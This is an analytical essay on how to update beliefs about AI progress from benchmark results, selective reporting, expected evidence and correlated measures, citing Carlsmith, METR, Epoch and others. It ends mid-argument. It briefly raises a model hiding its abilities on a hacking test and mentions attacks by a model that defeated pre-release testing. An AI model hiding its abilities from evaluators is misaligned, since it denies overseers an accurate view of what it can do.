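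Reporting only selected results can make them much weaker evidence, even if they are all true. Suppose a new model has a 50% chance of setting a record on any given benchmark if it is a real advance and a 20% chance if it isn't. A record on a benchmark named beforehand has a likelihood ratio of 2.5. Now suppose the company tries ten benchmarks and announces any record it gets. If the benchmarks are independent (in practice they overlap), the chance of at least one record is 99.9% for a real advance and 89% otherwise, so the news that the model has set a record has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1.

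Carnap held that people should base their credences on all the evidence they have, which he called the requirement of total evidence. A reader's evidence includes how a result reached them. If they know that a company picked the result as its best of ten, they should ask how likely it is that the best of ten would be this good under each hypothesis they are comparing.

Good news can lower a credence in this way. Suppose a company always announces its best result, and a reader starts with a credence of 20%, again an illustrative figure, in transformative AI by 2035.

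| Best result the company has | Chance if transformative AI arrives by 2035 | Chance if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | New credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 60% | 20% | 3 | 43% |
| Modest | 30% | 50% | 0.6 | 13% |
| None | 10% | 30% | 0.33 | 8% |

The company can produce at least a modest result in 90% of the futures where transformative AI arrives by 2035 and 70% of those where it doesn't. A reader who learns only that such a result exists should therefore raise their estimate that transformative AI arrives by 2035 from 20% to 24%. A reader who knows it is the company's best result should instead lower their estimate to 13%, because the company would have presented a strong result if it had one. Similarly, if the most persuasive case a well-informed advocate can make is weak, a listener who expected a better one has reason to become less confident in the conclusion.

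This reasoning fails if the company has other reasons for silence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that, before METR published it in November, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to protect information that could help other AI developers. Removing such information may hide the strongest results, so readers shouldn't assume that the published results are the strongest. Disclosing the removal helps readers correct for it. METR (2026) similarly states at the top of its summary on Claude Mythos 5.2 that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version.

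METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report is a good example of using all the evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any of its less capable models, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the argument inadequate, partly because it relied on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". From the report alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. But METR had also evaluated the model itself, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field of research since its release. METR therefore agreed that the risk was very low. Anthropic's weak argument might reasonably have made a reader more worried if they had seen nothing else, but not if they knew everything METR knew.

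### An audit of the evidence behind AI forecasts

Many forecasts extend a trend in benchmark scores or in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Costa (2026) set out to build such a forecast but concluded that the public record couldn't support it without strong extra assumptions. The resulting paper, *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audits that record instead. It covers 62 AI systems and 144 dated events up to August 12, 2026, including model releases, benchmark results, corrections and field experiments, with a source for each figure.

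Only seven of the 62 systems had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Companies that keep their models closed seldom disclose compute, and Costa found no estimate for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every one released in 2026. All 35 open-weight systems, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had compute estimates, but none had a METR time horizon. These gaps make it very hard to tell from public data how much of the growth in time horizons comes from larger training runs.

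Changing a test can also distort the apparent rate of progress. METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, and Costa compared the seven systems with scores on both versions. Each doubling of the horizon on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.39. Someone who joined the two series together could mistake part of this change for faster progress in AI. The slope between MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, and its harder successor was even less stable, ranging from about 1 to about 2 depending on the mathematical scale Costa used for the scores. Costa estimates that researchers would need to run 23 to 31 systems on both versions of a test to detect a 10% distortion reliably. The METR comparison had seven systems and the MMLU comparison had six.

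The evidence also comes from very few places. METR supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative findings, or 73%, and only six of the 71 came from peer-reviewed publications. By a standard measure of concentration, the findings effectively come from fewer than two sources. METR's figures share tasks and methods, so a flaw in those could affect all 52. Costa doesn't blame METR for this, and says its openness about its limitations made the audit possible.

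Costa, the audit's only author, chose the systems partly because they had the records the planned forecast needed, which partly explains METR's large share. A wider search might have found more variety. The audit also treats the old scores as exact when comparing test versions, although they aren't. The finding about missing compute is more reliable, because a different sample could hardly include figures that companies never published.

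Costa still thinks dated forecasts are possible. They should specify the version of the benchmark, the setup and computing budget behind each score, and how far their sources depend on one another. Forecasters should also decide in advance how they will test their predictions against later results. AI companies may have much denser records and could perhaps forecast better with them, but outsiders would have no way to check.

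## Results that were already expected

Even a genuine, carefully measured result may justify only a small update, because a reader who expected it should already have adjusted their estimate. The size of that earlier adjustment follows from conservation of expected evidence, the rule that a person's current credence must equal the average of the credences they might have later, weighted by their probability.

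The rule takes two lines to derive. A hypothesis H can be true together with the evidence E or without it:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)

By the definition of conditional probability, this is the same as

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not-E) × P(not-E)

The right side is the average of the two credences a person might have after looking, weighted by how likely each is. Rearranging it shows how a possible rise must balance a possible fall:

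[P(H given E) − P(H)] × P(E) = [P(H) − P(H given not-E)] × P(not-E)

Suppose someone is 90% sure that the next model will break a certain record, and would raise their credence in short timelines by two percentage points if it did. If the model fails, they have to lower their credence by 18 points, because the expected rise (0.9 × 2) must equal the expected fall (0.1 × 18).

Yudkowsky (2007) named the rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. The psychiatrist in Dawes's example broke it by counting both an accusation and a denial as signs of guilt. An alarmed reader breaks it by treating a high score on a hacking test as a sign of danger and a low score as a sign that the model is dangerous enough to hide its abilities. A dismissive reader breaks it by saying that an AI's failure at a task shows it can't think and that its success shows the task never required thinking.

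The rule also means that a person should not expect gathering evidence to make them, on average, more confident in a given conclusion. Someone who is sure that a year of reading AI news will leave them more worried should be more worried today.

### Carlsmith's 42%

In a 2023 essay, Carlsmith observed that whenever a company released a much better model, many people who tried it became more worried about AI. That makes sense if the improvement surprised them, but if they had expected it, they should have been worried already.

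His example was GPT-6, which was then hypothetical. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", whatever that means to them. They would put the probability of doom (an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI) at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their probability of doom today should be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

Someone who already expects GPT-6 to be alarmingly intelligent might need to raise their estimate of AI risk by only eight percentage points if it turns out that way. Their estimate before the release should already reflect most of the worry.

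Carlsmith thinks people often get this wrong because a distant danger doesn't feel real. Asked in advance how likely doom would be if GPT-6 were scary smart, the same person might say 20%, which makes their estimate today 18%. Then they meet the model, and their gut says 50%. A clever opponent could profit from this, at least in principle. The person would agree today that, if GPT-6 is scary smart, they will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom, because they expect to value it at $20. When the time comes, they will value it at $50. (Collecting the winnings would be a problem.)

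Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake. His 2021 estimate of a 5% chance of catastrophe implied that he would put the chance at only about 8% once the relevant AI systems were possible and affordable. On reflection, he expected that machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion would frighten him far more than that. This helps explain why he soon raised his overall estimate above 10%.

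People should defer to the credences they expect to hold later only if they expect those credences to be reasonable. Carlsmith notes that people with a phobia of flying know their estimate of the chance of a crash will shoot up once they are on board, but they shouldn't raise it now. He trusts his future self about AI because that self will have seen more. A reader who thinks product launches make people hysterical can consistently refuse to raise their estimate of AI risk in anticipation of that hysteria, but they should then also ignore it in themselves when the launch comes.

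### How much more worried one can expect to become

Conservation of expected evidence also limits how likely a person can think it is that their credence will multiply. Suppose their credence is c, and they see a probability q that it will one day reach x times c. Even if it fell to zero in every other case, the average of their later credences would be q × x × c. That can't exceed c, so

q ≤ 1/x

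People should therefore give at most a 50% chance that their estimate will ever double, and at most a 10% chance that it will ever grow tenfold. Someone who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 1% should be at least 90% sure that their estimate will never reach 10%.

The limit is strictest for people with very low estimates. Carlsmith gives the example of the philosopher David Thorstad, whose estimate is 0.00002%, or one in five million. Someone with that estimate can give at most a 0.01% chance to ever seeing evidence that raises it to 0.2%. If they also think that an impressive GPT-6 is more likely than not, seeing one can at most double their estimate, to 0.00004%. Thorstad also doubts that estimating AI risk is methodologically sound, and Carlsmith suspects that this disagreement matters more.

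Some sceptics say they will worry when a leading journal publishes the argument for doom. If they think there is a 10% chance of such a paper, and it would raise their estimate of doom to 1%, their estimate should already be at least 0.1%. The same reasoning applies to pessimists. Someone who is 99.99% sure of doom must think there is less than a 1% chance that their estimate will ever fall to 99%.

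Coherence also limits how often a person can expect their estimate to swing back and forth. A move from 20% to 30% has a probability of at most 2/3. A move from 30% back to 20% has a probability of at most 7/8, because credence in the opposite claim rises from 70% to 80%. Ten round trips therefore have a probability of less than half a percent. Someone who expects to keep alternating between hope and fear for the next year doesn't have coherent credences.

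Carlsmith warns against using the limit as a reason to stick to a bad number. Someone pressed for the probability that the next US president will be a potato might say one in 10^50, and a moment later one in 10^40. They have raised their estimate ten-billion-fold without any evidence, but this shows only that neither number meant much. Many people's first estimates of AI risk are probably similar. A sceptic who starts at one in five million but finds 20% reasonable on reflection should not feel bound by the earlier figure.

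### Updates with a predictable direction

A rational person can sometimes predict which way they will update next. Someone who is 99% sure that a candidate won yesterday's election, and is about to open the newspaper, should be 99% sure that their confidence is about to rise. It will probably rise by one percentage point, but it might fall by 99.

Greg Lewis, who has written in defence of forecasters on this point, gives a less extreme example. In January 2022, a forecaster thinks Emmanuel Macron has a 60% chance of re-election as president of France. The next piece of news will either raise this to 63% or lower it to 54%. If q is the probability of the rise, conservation of expected evidence requires

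q × 63% + (1 − q) × 54% = 60%

This gives 9q = 6, so q is 2/3. The forecaster should think a rise twice as likely as a fall, but has no reason to change the forecast today, because the fall would be twice as large. As Lewis points out more generally, someone who thinks a claim is probably true should usually expect the next evidence to favour it. Forecasts with a deadline often drift for another reason. For example, the chance that a large asteroid hits the Earth by a given year falls slightly with each day without an impact.

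A predictable update can even move an estimate away from the truth for a while. In an example Carlsmith takes from the researcher Katja Grace, a boat is heading down a river, and there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. There is therefore an 80% chance that they will see no sign and raise their estimate to 10%, even though they will probably survive. Similarly, someone who thinks AGI will probably arrive and probably be safe should expect to become somewhat more worried as it approaches, though a rise from 8% to 10% is much smaller than a rise to 50%.

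Yudkowsky is more critical of predictable updates. He wrote that being a slightly better Bayesian means spending your life watching others slowly update in directions you did six years earlier. He thinks a sane person's beliefs should look like a "random epistemic walk". He wondered whether Metaculus would do better by predicting its own forecast three years ahead.

Forecasts that move steadily in one direction are not in general a sign of irrationality, for the reasons Lewis gives. But the criticism may still be fair for particular forecasts, since forecasters who update too slowly also produce this pattern. One commenter on Lewis's argument guessed that the pattern is about twice as likely from slow forecasters as from good ones, but admitted that the ratio was made up.

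Being ahead of the crowd is also poor evidence of better judgement. Lewis imagines ten questions on which a well-calibrated crowd says 90% and one bold forecaster says 99%. Nine of the ten events happen. On those nine, the crowd moves towards the bold forecaster, who looks impressive. But the bold forecaster has a worse Brier score, a standard measure of error, at 0.196 compared with the crowd's 0.180, because the one miss adds more error than the nine small gains remove.

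*Information Validates the Prior* proves that, under certain conditions, two Bayesians who start from different beliefs each expect better information to bring the other's estimate closer to their own. Suppose Anne gives short timelines a probability of 80% and Bob gives them 20%, and they await a test that points the right way 75% of the time. On average, Anne expects Bob to rise to about 31%, while Bob expects Anne to fall to about 69%. So if Yudkowsky expects others to move towards his view, Marcus should likewise expect others to move towards his. Being right on many questions is evidence of better judgment, but this expectation alone isn't.

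### How much movement is too much

A steady drift in a credence can be rational, but there is a limit to how much a person should change their mind overall. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) turns this idea into a test. Movement is measured as the sum of the squared changes in a credence p. Uncertainty is measured as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a Bayesian whose starting credence is accurate, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

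Their proof looks at one step. Let p be the credence before the step and r the credence after it. Movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(r − p)² − [p(1 − p) − r(1 − r)] = (2p − 1)(p − r)

Since p is already known, 2p − 1 is a fixed number, and conservation of expected evidence says that r equals p on average. The expected difference is therefore zero at every step. If the question eventually has a definite answer, the credence ends at 0% or 100%, where no uncertainty is left, so

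expected sum of squared changes = p(1 − p)

where p is now the starting credence. Two coin tosses show how this works. The chance of two heads starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, it falls to zero and stays there, for a total movement of 0.25², or 1/16. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50%, and the second toss sends it to 0% or 100%, for a total of 1/16 + 1/4, or 5/16. Each happens half the time, so the average is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

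Kwa reaches a striking figure by the same route in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*. Someone who starts at 50% has an expected movement of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. A one-point change contributes only 0.01², or 0.0001. If they always move one point at a time, the number of moves they should expect to make before they know the answer is

0.25 / 0.0001 = 2,500

If a risk estimate starts at 50% and moves one percentage point at a time, with up and down equally likely, it takes an average of 2,500 moves to reach 0% or 100%. Spread evenly over ten years, that is four or five moves a week. The average is 1,600 moves for an estimate that starts at 20%, and 99 for one that starts at 1%.

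A reader named Lawrence objected that these averages can mislead. Starting from 1%, the first one-point move has an even chance of reaching zero and ending the process. Larger moves also use up the total much faster, since 25 moves of ten points contribute as much as 2,500 of one point. And evidence might not arrive gradually. Suppose doom would either strike without warning at some point in the next ten years or never come. A person starting at 50% would then lower their estimate by roughly a tenth of a point each week, and would make a larger move only if doom came.

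Kwa and Lawrence eventually agreed that some reasonable models, but not all, imply a one-point update in most weeks. Kwa thinks AI provides enough news for frequent small updates, while Lawrence is unsure how many people that applies to. Neither recommends trying to make more small updates. The calculation is still useful as a reminder that a rational person need not wait for something dramatic before changing their estimate. A forecaster who follows AI closely may be right to change theirs a little most weeks.

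Another reader reported moving by five points every one to three weeks. Someone who starts at 50% and moves five points at a time should expect about 100 moves in all, or ten a year over a decade. Moving every two weeks for ten years would bring the total movement to about 0.65, more than twice the expected 0.25. This wouldn't prove the person irrational, because the tightest limit Augenblick and Rabin prove for a start at 50% is that a Bayesian has at most a 5% chance of total movement above 2.07.

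Too little movement is even harder to detect. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's examples, a politician wins unless they make a gaffe, so an observer's credence in victory rises slightly each day that nothing happens and reaches 100% with hardly any movement. A single smooth series of credences therefore can't show that a forecaster updates too little. Series of expected dates or quantities are harder to judge, because even large swings may be reasonable if the range of possible values is wide enough. Yudkowsky's charge is therefore very hard to support with one forecast of when AGI will arrive.

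Testing for these errors requires many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin examined over 3,000 people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events and found 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty warranted. In a large sports betting market, movement and uncertainty reduction were about equal once they had removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise. Ordinary people may do much worse. Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make*, found that movement in Americans' wage expectations was more than five times the reduction in uncertainty. These results suggest that overreaction is at least as common as the slow updating Yudkowsky complains of.

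### Alexander's case against learning from dramatic events

The writer Scott Alexander argued in 2024 that people nearly always update too much on single dramatic events. His main example was the dispute over whether Covid leaked from a laboratory. Suppose a person thinks the chance of a laboratory leak causing a pandemic is equally likely to be 33% or 10% per decade. Their overall estimate is then 21.5% per decade.

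Suppose Covid was a leak. That outcome is 3.3 times as likely under the theory that leaks are common as under its rival, so the theory's probability rises from 50% to about 77%. The overall risk for the next decade becomes 0.77 × 33% + 0.23 × 10%, or between 27% and 28% (Alexander gives 27.5%). If there was no leak, the risk falls to about 20%. Alexander argues that anyone who would restrict dangerous research at 27.5% should probably restrict it at 20% as well. Learning that Covid was a leak would justify some change in the estimate, but not a change from indifference to panic.

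He thinks the same of the attacks of September 11, 2001. Analysts could have estimated beforehand from the record of smaller attacks that an enormous one would come, say, once in 50 years, and prepared accordingly. When it came, they could have continued the same preparations.

Alexander allows several exceptions:

- A dramatic event may remind people to take account of years of data they had neglected.
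- It may reveal a flaw in their model, such as a terrorist group nobody knew about.
- It may be so unlikely on their existing view that a single instance should overturn it, as if King Charles turned out to be a lizard.
- It may show how something works instead of being one more draw from a known distribution. A spouse who cheats at the first opportunity has revealed something lasting.

Many AI results fall under at least one of these cases. Anyone who last thought about timelines in 2022 has neglected four years of progress. A new proof gives them a reason to catch up, and their total update should be much larger than the proof alone would justify. The attacks by Claude Mythos 5 revealed a flaw in the risk model of anyone who had relied on testing before release.

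The exception for very unlikely events depends on how unlikely the result was. In Alexander's example, a leak had a 10% chance per decade even under the more optimistic theory. If that chance had been only 0.1%, a single leak would have doubled the estimated overall risk, from about 17% to 33%. By the superforecasters' estimate of 10%, the Riemann proof was a surprise, but far less unlikely than a lizard king. For a reader who had thought that AI would never do original mathematics, the proof was closer to that kind of event.

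The last exception probably matters most. When an AI first proves a famous theorem, the model keeps that ability and other developers can try to reproduce it, whereas a pandemic this decade doesn't make laboratories permanently better at causing pandemics. First instances can therefore justify larger updates than Alexander's arithmetic suggests. Later instances are much more like his other cases. A new model that extends a trend by the expected amount adds little to a long record, and the time to reconsider is when several models in a row fall above or below the trend.

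Alexander also distinguishes between what people should learn from an event and what it makes possible. Insiders already knew about sexual abuse in Hollywood, he says, but the accusations against Harvey Weinstein showed everyone who wanted to act that others wanted to as well. An AI result could likewise make new laws possible without changing any well-informed person's estimate of the risk.

Some experimental evidence supports both Alexander's complaint and Yudkowsky's. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If readers of AI news do the same, they make too much of each new record and too little of the rare result that should change their minds.

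### Evidence one already had

Expected results shade into results that a person already knows. The philosopher Clark Glymour showed that these pose a problem for the Bayesian account of evidence. In 1915, Albert Einstein argued for general relativity by showing that it explained an oddity in the orbit of Mercury. Physicists found this very persuasive, although astronomers had known about the oddity for more than half a century. But as Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, pointed out, if E is already certain, then P(E) is 1 and so is P(E given T) for any theory T that had some chance of being true. Bayes' theorem then gives

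P(T given E) = P(T) × 1 / 1 = P(T)

and the orbit of Mercury can't support relativity at all. The same would go for a reader who first meets an argument about AI risk today and wants to weigh it against capability results from last year.

One reply is to use the credence a person would have had in E before learning it. This is easy for a coin toss, but Glymour objects that there is no single earlier credence to use for Mercury. Urbain Le Verrier first calculated the oddity in the mid-nineteenth century, Simon Newcomb got a substantially higher value around 1890, and Eric Doolittle confirmed Newcomb's value by a different method in 1912. AI results raise the same difficulty. The size of the update from the Olympiad gold medal depends on whether one uses the credence from 2022, when Christiano made his bet, or from the eve of the contest.

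In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, Garber thinks this reply can explain why Mercury still counts as evidence for relativity, but not why Einstein became more confident. Einstein had learned that his theory implied a fact about Mercury he already knew. Standard Bayesian theory cannot account for this, because it assumes that a rational person already knows every logical consequence of their beliefs. Garber finds that assumption absurd. He says that not knowing the first prime number above a million is no more irrational than not knowing how many books the Library of Congress holds. Glymour accepts that discovering a connection between theory and evidence is what matters, but doubts that the connection is simply logical implication.

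Someone who has known for years that AI writes good code can make the same kind of discovery by realising how much of AI research consists of writing code. They are right to shorten their timelines, even though nothing new has happened. Garber adds that a theory gains no further support from evidence it was built to fit. If someone writes a scenario of the next five years to match the results of 2026, those results can't then count as support for it.

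People can also know a fact and what follows from it, yet fail to use them. In *Fragmentation and Old Evidence*, Fleisher describes a woman who knows that her room is nine feet square and knows how to calculate an area, but has no idea how much carpet to buy when she is in the shop. He proposes treating a mind as several compartments, each with its own credences. A person uses only some of these compartments for a given task. Fleisher uses this idea to solve Glymour's problem. To judge how strongly a known fact supports a theory, a person sets up a compartment in which they don't yet take that fact for granted.

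In April 2023, Carlsmith read about an experiment in which 25 AI agents lived in a simulated town and organised a Valentine's Day party. His gut reaction was to feel more inclined to think that our own world is a simulation. The year before, he had already been nearly certain that he would one day see such an experiment, and a friend had told him he would. The paper gave him almost no new information, but it made something he already believed feel real.

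Such a moment can be a good reason to change an estimate if the earlier one left out something the person knew. The change is then a correction, and its size should not depend on the likelihood ratio of the news. But a person who raises an estimate that already included the result, because the result has become vivid, counts the same evidence twice. A reader of the Riemann proof can check for this by asking what timelines they would have given a month earlier if told to assume that AI would prove the hypothesis by the end of the year. If those timelines match their current ones, they have updated consistently. If those timelines are much longer, either they had not thought it through then or they are overreacting now.

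## When many results count as one

Many small updates can add up to a large one. Suppose someone gives a hypothesis a 5% chance and then sees ten results, each 1.5 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. If the results are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply:

1.5^10 ≈ 58

The odds rise from 0.053 to about 3, and the credence rises from 5% to 75%. One result alone would have raised it only to 7%.

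This multiplication requires two kinds of independence, one for each side of the likelihood ratio:

P(E1 and E2 given H) = P(E1 given H) × P(E2 given H)

P(E1 and E2 given not-H) = P(E1 given not-H) × P(E2 given not-H)

If we assume that H is true, learning the first result must not change the probability of the second, and the same must hold if we assume that H is false. The results can still be dependent overall. Two honest witnesses to a robbery will tend to name the same man because he did it, and their agreement is strong evidence. Their agreement is much weaker evidence if they talked to each other before naming him.

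AI results often have something in common besides the hypothesis, because one advance in training can raise a model's scores on many tests. Suppose, as an illustration, that such an advance has a 50% chance if H is true and a 25% chance if it is false. Each result then has an 80% chance with the advance and a 20% chance without it. By the chain formula, a single result has a 50% chance if H is true and a 35% chance if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 1.43. Multiplying ten of these gives 35. But all ten results depend on the same advance, so the correct ratio is

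(0.5 × 0.8^10 + 0.5 × 0.2^10) / (0.25 × 0.8^10 + 0.75 × 0.2^10) = 2.0

| Results seen | Correct ratio | Ratio from multiplying | Correct credence, from 5% | Credence from multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 7% | 7% |
| 2 | 1.79 | 2.04 | 9% | 10% |
| 3 | 1.94 | 2.9 | 9% | 13% |
| 10 | 2.0 | 35 | 10% | 65% |

As in the earlier chains, the correct ratio can't exceed the ratio for certainty about the middle step, which here is 0.5 / 0.25, or 2. After three results, a reader is already at least 95% sure that the advance happened. If only seven of the ten results had occurred, the ratio would still be 1.98.

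Dependence can also make results stronger evidence together than multiplying their individual strengths would suggest. Suppose a company without a general advance could train a model to set a record in coding or mathematics, but not both. Either record alone would be weak evidence of a general advance, but the two together would prove it.

### Benchmark scores that rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

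Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, went further and put models and benchmarks on one scale. They gave each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumed that

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Models that took both an old benchmark and a new one link the two, so the method can compare models that never took the same test. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, this one number per model accounted for an average of 81% of the variation.

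It also predicted METR's time horizons. Ho and colleagues fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models METR had tested, and on the rest it accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Anyone who has seen a new model's other scores therefore learns less from its time horizon. Ho and colleagues point out that the method can itself double-count, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding any new questions.

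Psychologists have studied a similar pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that scores on very different mental tests tend to rise and fall together. They often measure it by finding the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between people. That sum, the first principal component, typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that the first principal component accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 AI models on five benchmarks. Krakauer also cites an earlier analysis of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, in which the figure was about 66%. It was about half in an analysis in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* that was limited to benchmarks created since 2023.

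The highest of these figures probably overstate how closely abilities are linked. As Krakauer notes, early models are bad at everything and late models are good at everything, which produces a correlation even between unrelated skills. Height and vocabulary are similarly correlated among schoolchildren because both increase with age. Using four benchmarks over shorter periods, Krakauer found that the share was 92% in 2023 and early 2024 but 64% from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length began to appear. The last period contains only four models, so this fall could be due to chance. If the fall is real, scores on different benchmarks have become less redundant.

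The Epoch analysis offers two explanations for why scores rise together. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but companies work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. The analysis found slight evidence for the contingent world in a second, much smaller component, which it called "Claudiness". Anthropic's Claude models were good at tasks that involve operating a computer but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, which roughly matched what Anthropic was thought to be working on.

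If the world is deep, meaning that one general ability drives most benchmark scores, ten records provide little more evidence than one, but even one suggests that the model has improved at jobs no benchmark covers. If the world is contingent, meaning that each skill has to be improved separately, the ten records count separately, but each is evidence mainly about its own skill. A reader who counts ten records as ten pieces of evidence, and also takes each one as a sign of general ability, is making two incompatible assumptions.

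### Three measures of an acceleration

The same problem affects evidence that AI progress has sped up. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved 1.95 times as fast on their scale from April 2024 as they had before. METR's time horizons also started to double faster in 2024. Neither finding is conclusive. On simulated data with no acceleration, the method Ho and colleagues used reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

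Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested for acceleration on four measures: an index based on the one-scale method, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data for each measure, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. It checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the process.

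On three of the four measures, two straight lines fitted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best, with no acceleration.

The three measures that sped up are far from independent. Epoch's general index and its mathematics index both include FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, and the same mock competition exam. All three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where companies can train models on answers that a machine can check. Epoch found no acceleration on WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike most recent training. That result is more informative than one from a fourth mathematics-heavy index would have been, but WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch could have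 missed an acceleration.

### Varied and repeated evidence

Scientists generally prefer varied evidence to more of the same. A second thermometer of a different make is a better check than a second reading from the first, because the two thermometers are unlikely to share a fault. Philosophers call this the variety-of-evidence thesis: other things equal, varied evidence supports a hypothesis more than repeated evidence does.

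In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed that the thesis can fail. They considered a source that is either reliable, in which case it always gives the right answer, or unreliable, in which case it answers at random. Write r for the chance that the source is reliable and a for the chance that an unreliable source gives a positive answer. Two positive reports from one source have a likelihood ratio of

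[r + (1 − r) × a²] / [(1 − r) × a²]

and one positive report from each of two independent sources has a ratio of

([r + (1 − r) × a] / [(1 − r) × a])²

If r and a are both 20%, the repeated reports have a ratio of 7.3 and the varied reports have a ratio of 5.1. An unreliable source would seldom give two positive answers in a row, so the second report is evidence that the source is reliable. In this model, the repeated reports have the higher ratio whenever (1 − a) × (1 − r) is more than one half.

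François Claveau replied in 2013 that unreliable sources often have a fixed bias instead of giving random results. A faulty thermometer, for example, may read two degrees too high every time. The table uses the same 20% chance of reliability and shows how much the kind of fault matters.

| If the source is unreliable | Ratio, one source twice | Ratio, two independent sources |
|---|---|---|
| Each answer is positive with a 20% chance | 7.3 | 5.1 |
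| Each answer is positive with a 60% chance | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| There is a 20% chance that every answer is positive, and otherwise none is | 2.25 | 5.1 |

If a source's bias is fixed, a second report from it adds nothing, and varied sources always give stronger evidence. But Claveau also found that making partly independent sources more independent doesn't always strengthen the evidence. In 2019 he and Olivier Grenier found further exceptions and concluded that the variety-of-evidence thesis is at best a rule of thumb.

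Counting repeated results as one is a good rule for AI benchmarks, because their most common faults persist from one test to the next. If a benchmark's answers have leaked into training data, they will probably raise the next model's score too. Running the same test again can rule out luck as the reason for a high score, but not leaked answers.

### Evidence from outside the benchmarks

The most useful additional evidence about AI therefore shares no sources of error with the existing evidence. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered several kinds of evidence in spring 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. By one index, the model represented six months of progress in two, but Todd thought a single data point should barely change the estimated trend.

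He prefers revenue because it is the hardest measure to game. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Leaked test answers can't explain this, but combined revenue can mislead because the mix of companies changes. Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the total grew faster, even if neither company's own growth rate rose.

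Todd also looked at AI chip rental prices, which had usually fallen by about 30% a year but had just risen by 30% in four months. The rise would make sense if AI had made each chip more valuable. Revenue and chip prices are largely independent of benchmarks but less independent of each other, since a surge in demand for one popular product could raise both.

Researchers' estimates of their own productivity are weaker evidence. Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, whereas Greenblatt put the figure at about 1.6. METR's first trial with programmers showed how wrong such estimates can be. People who work at an AI company have also usually seen its benchmark scores, which may influence their estimates. Trials like METR's and tests like Epoch's, which use an employer's real work, are more independent because someone outside the company measures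 the outcome.

Another option is a benchmark for a skill that companies have not trained for. If models improved on it as fast as on everything else, that would be evidence for the deep world. Epoch suggested this in its analysis of "Claudiness", but noted that outsiders can't tell which skills are unusual for a model because they don't know what its training data contained.

### Thirty-two solved problems

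In December 2026, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, more than in the period from 1992 to 2025. Suppose each solution had a likelihood ratio of 1.1 for transformative AI by 2035. If the solutions were independent evidence, the 32 together would have a ratio of 21, which would raise a credence of 5% to 53%.

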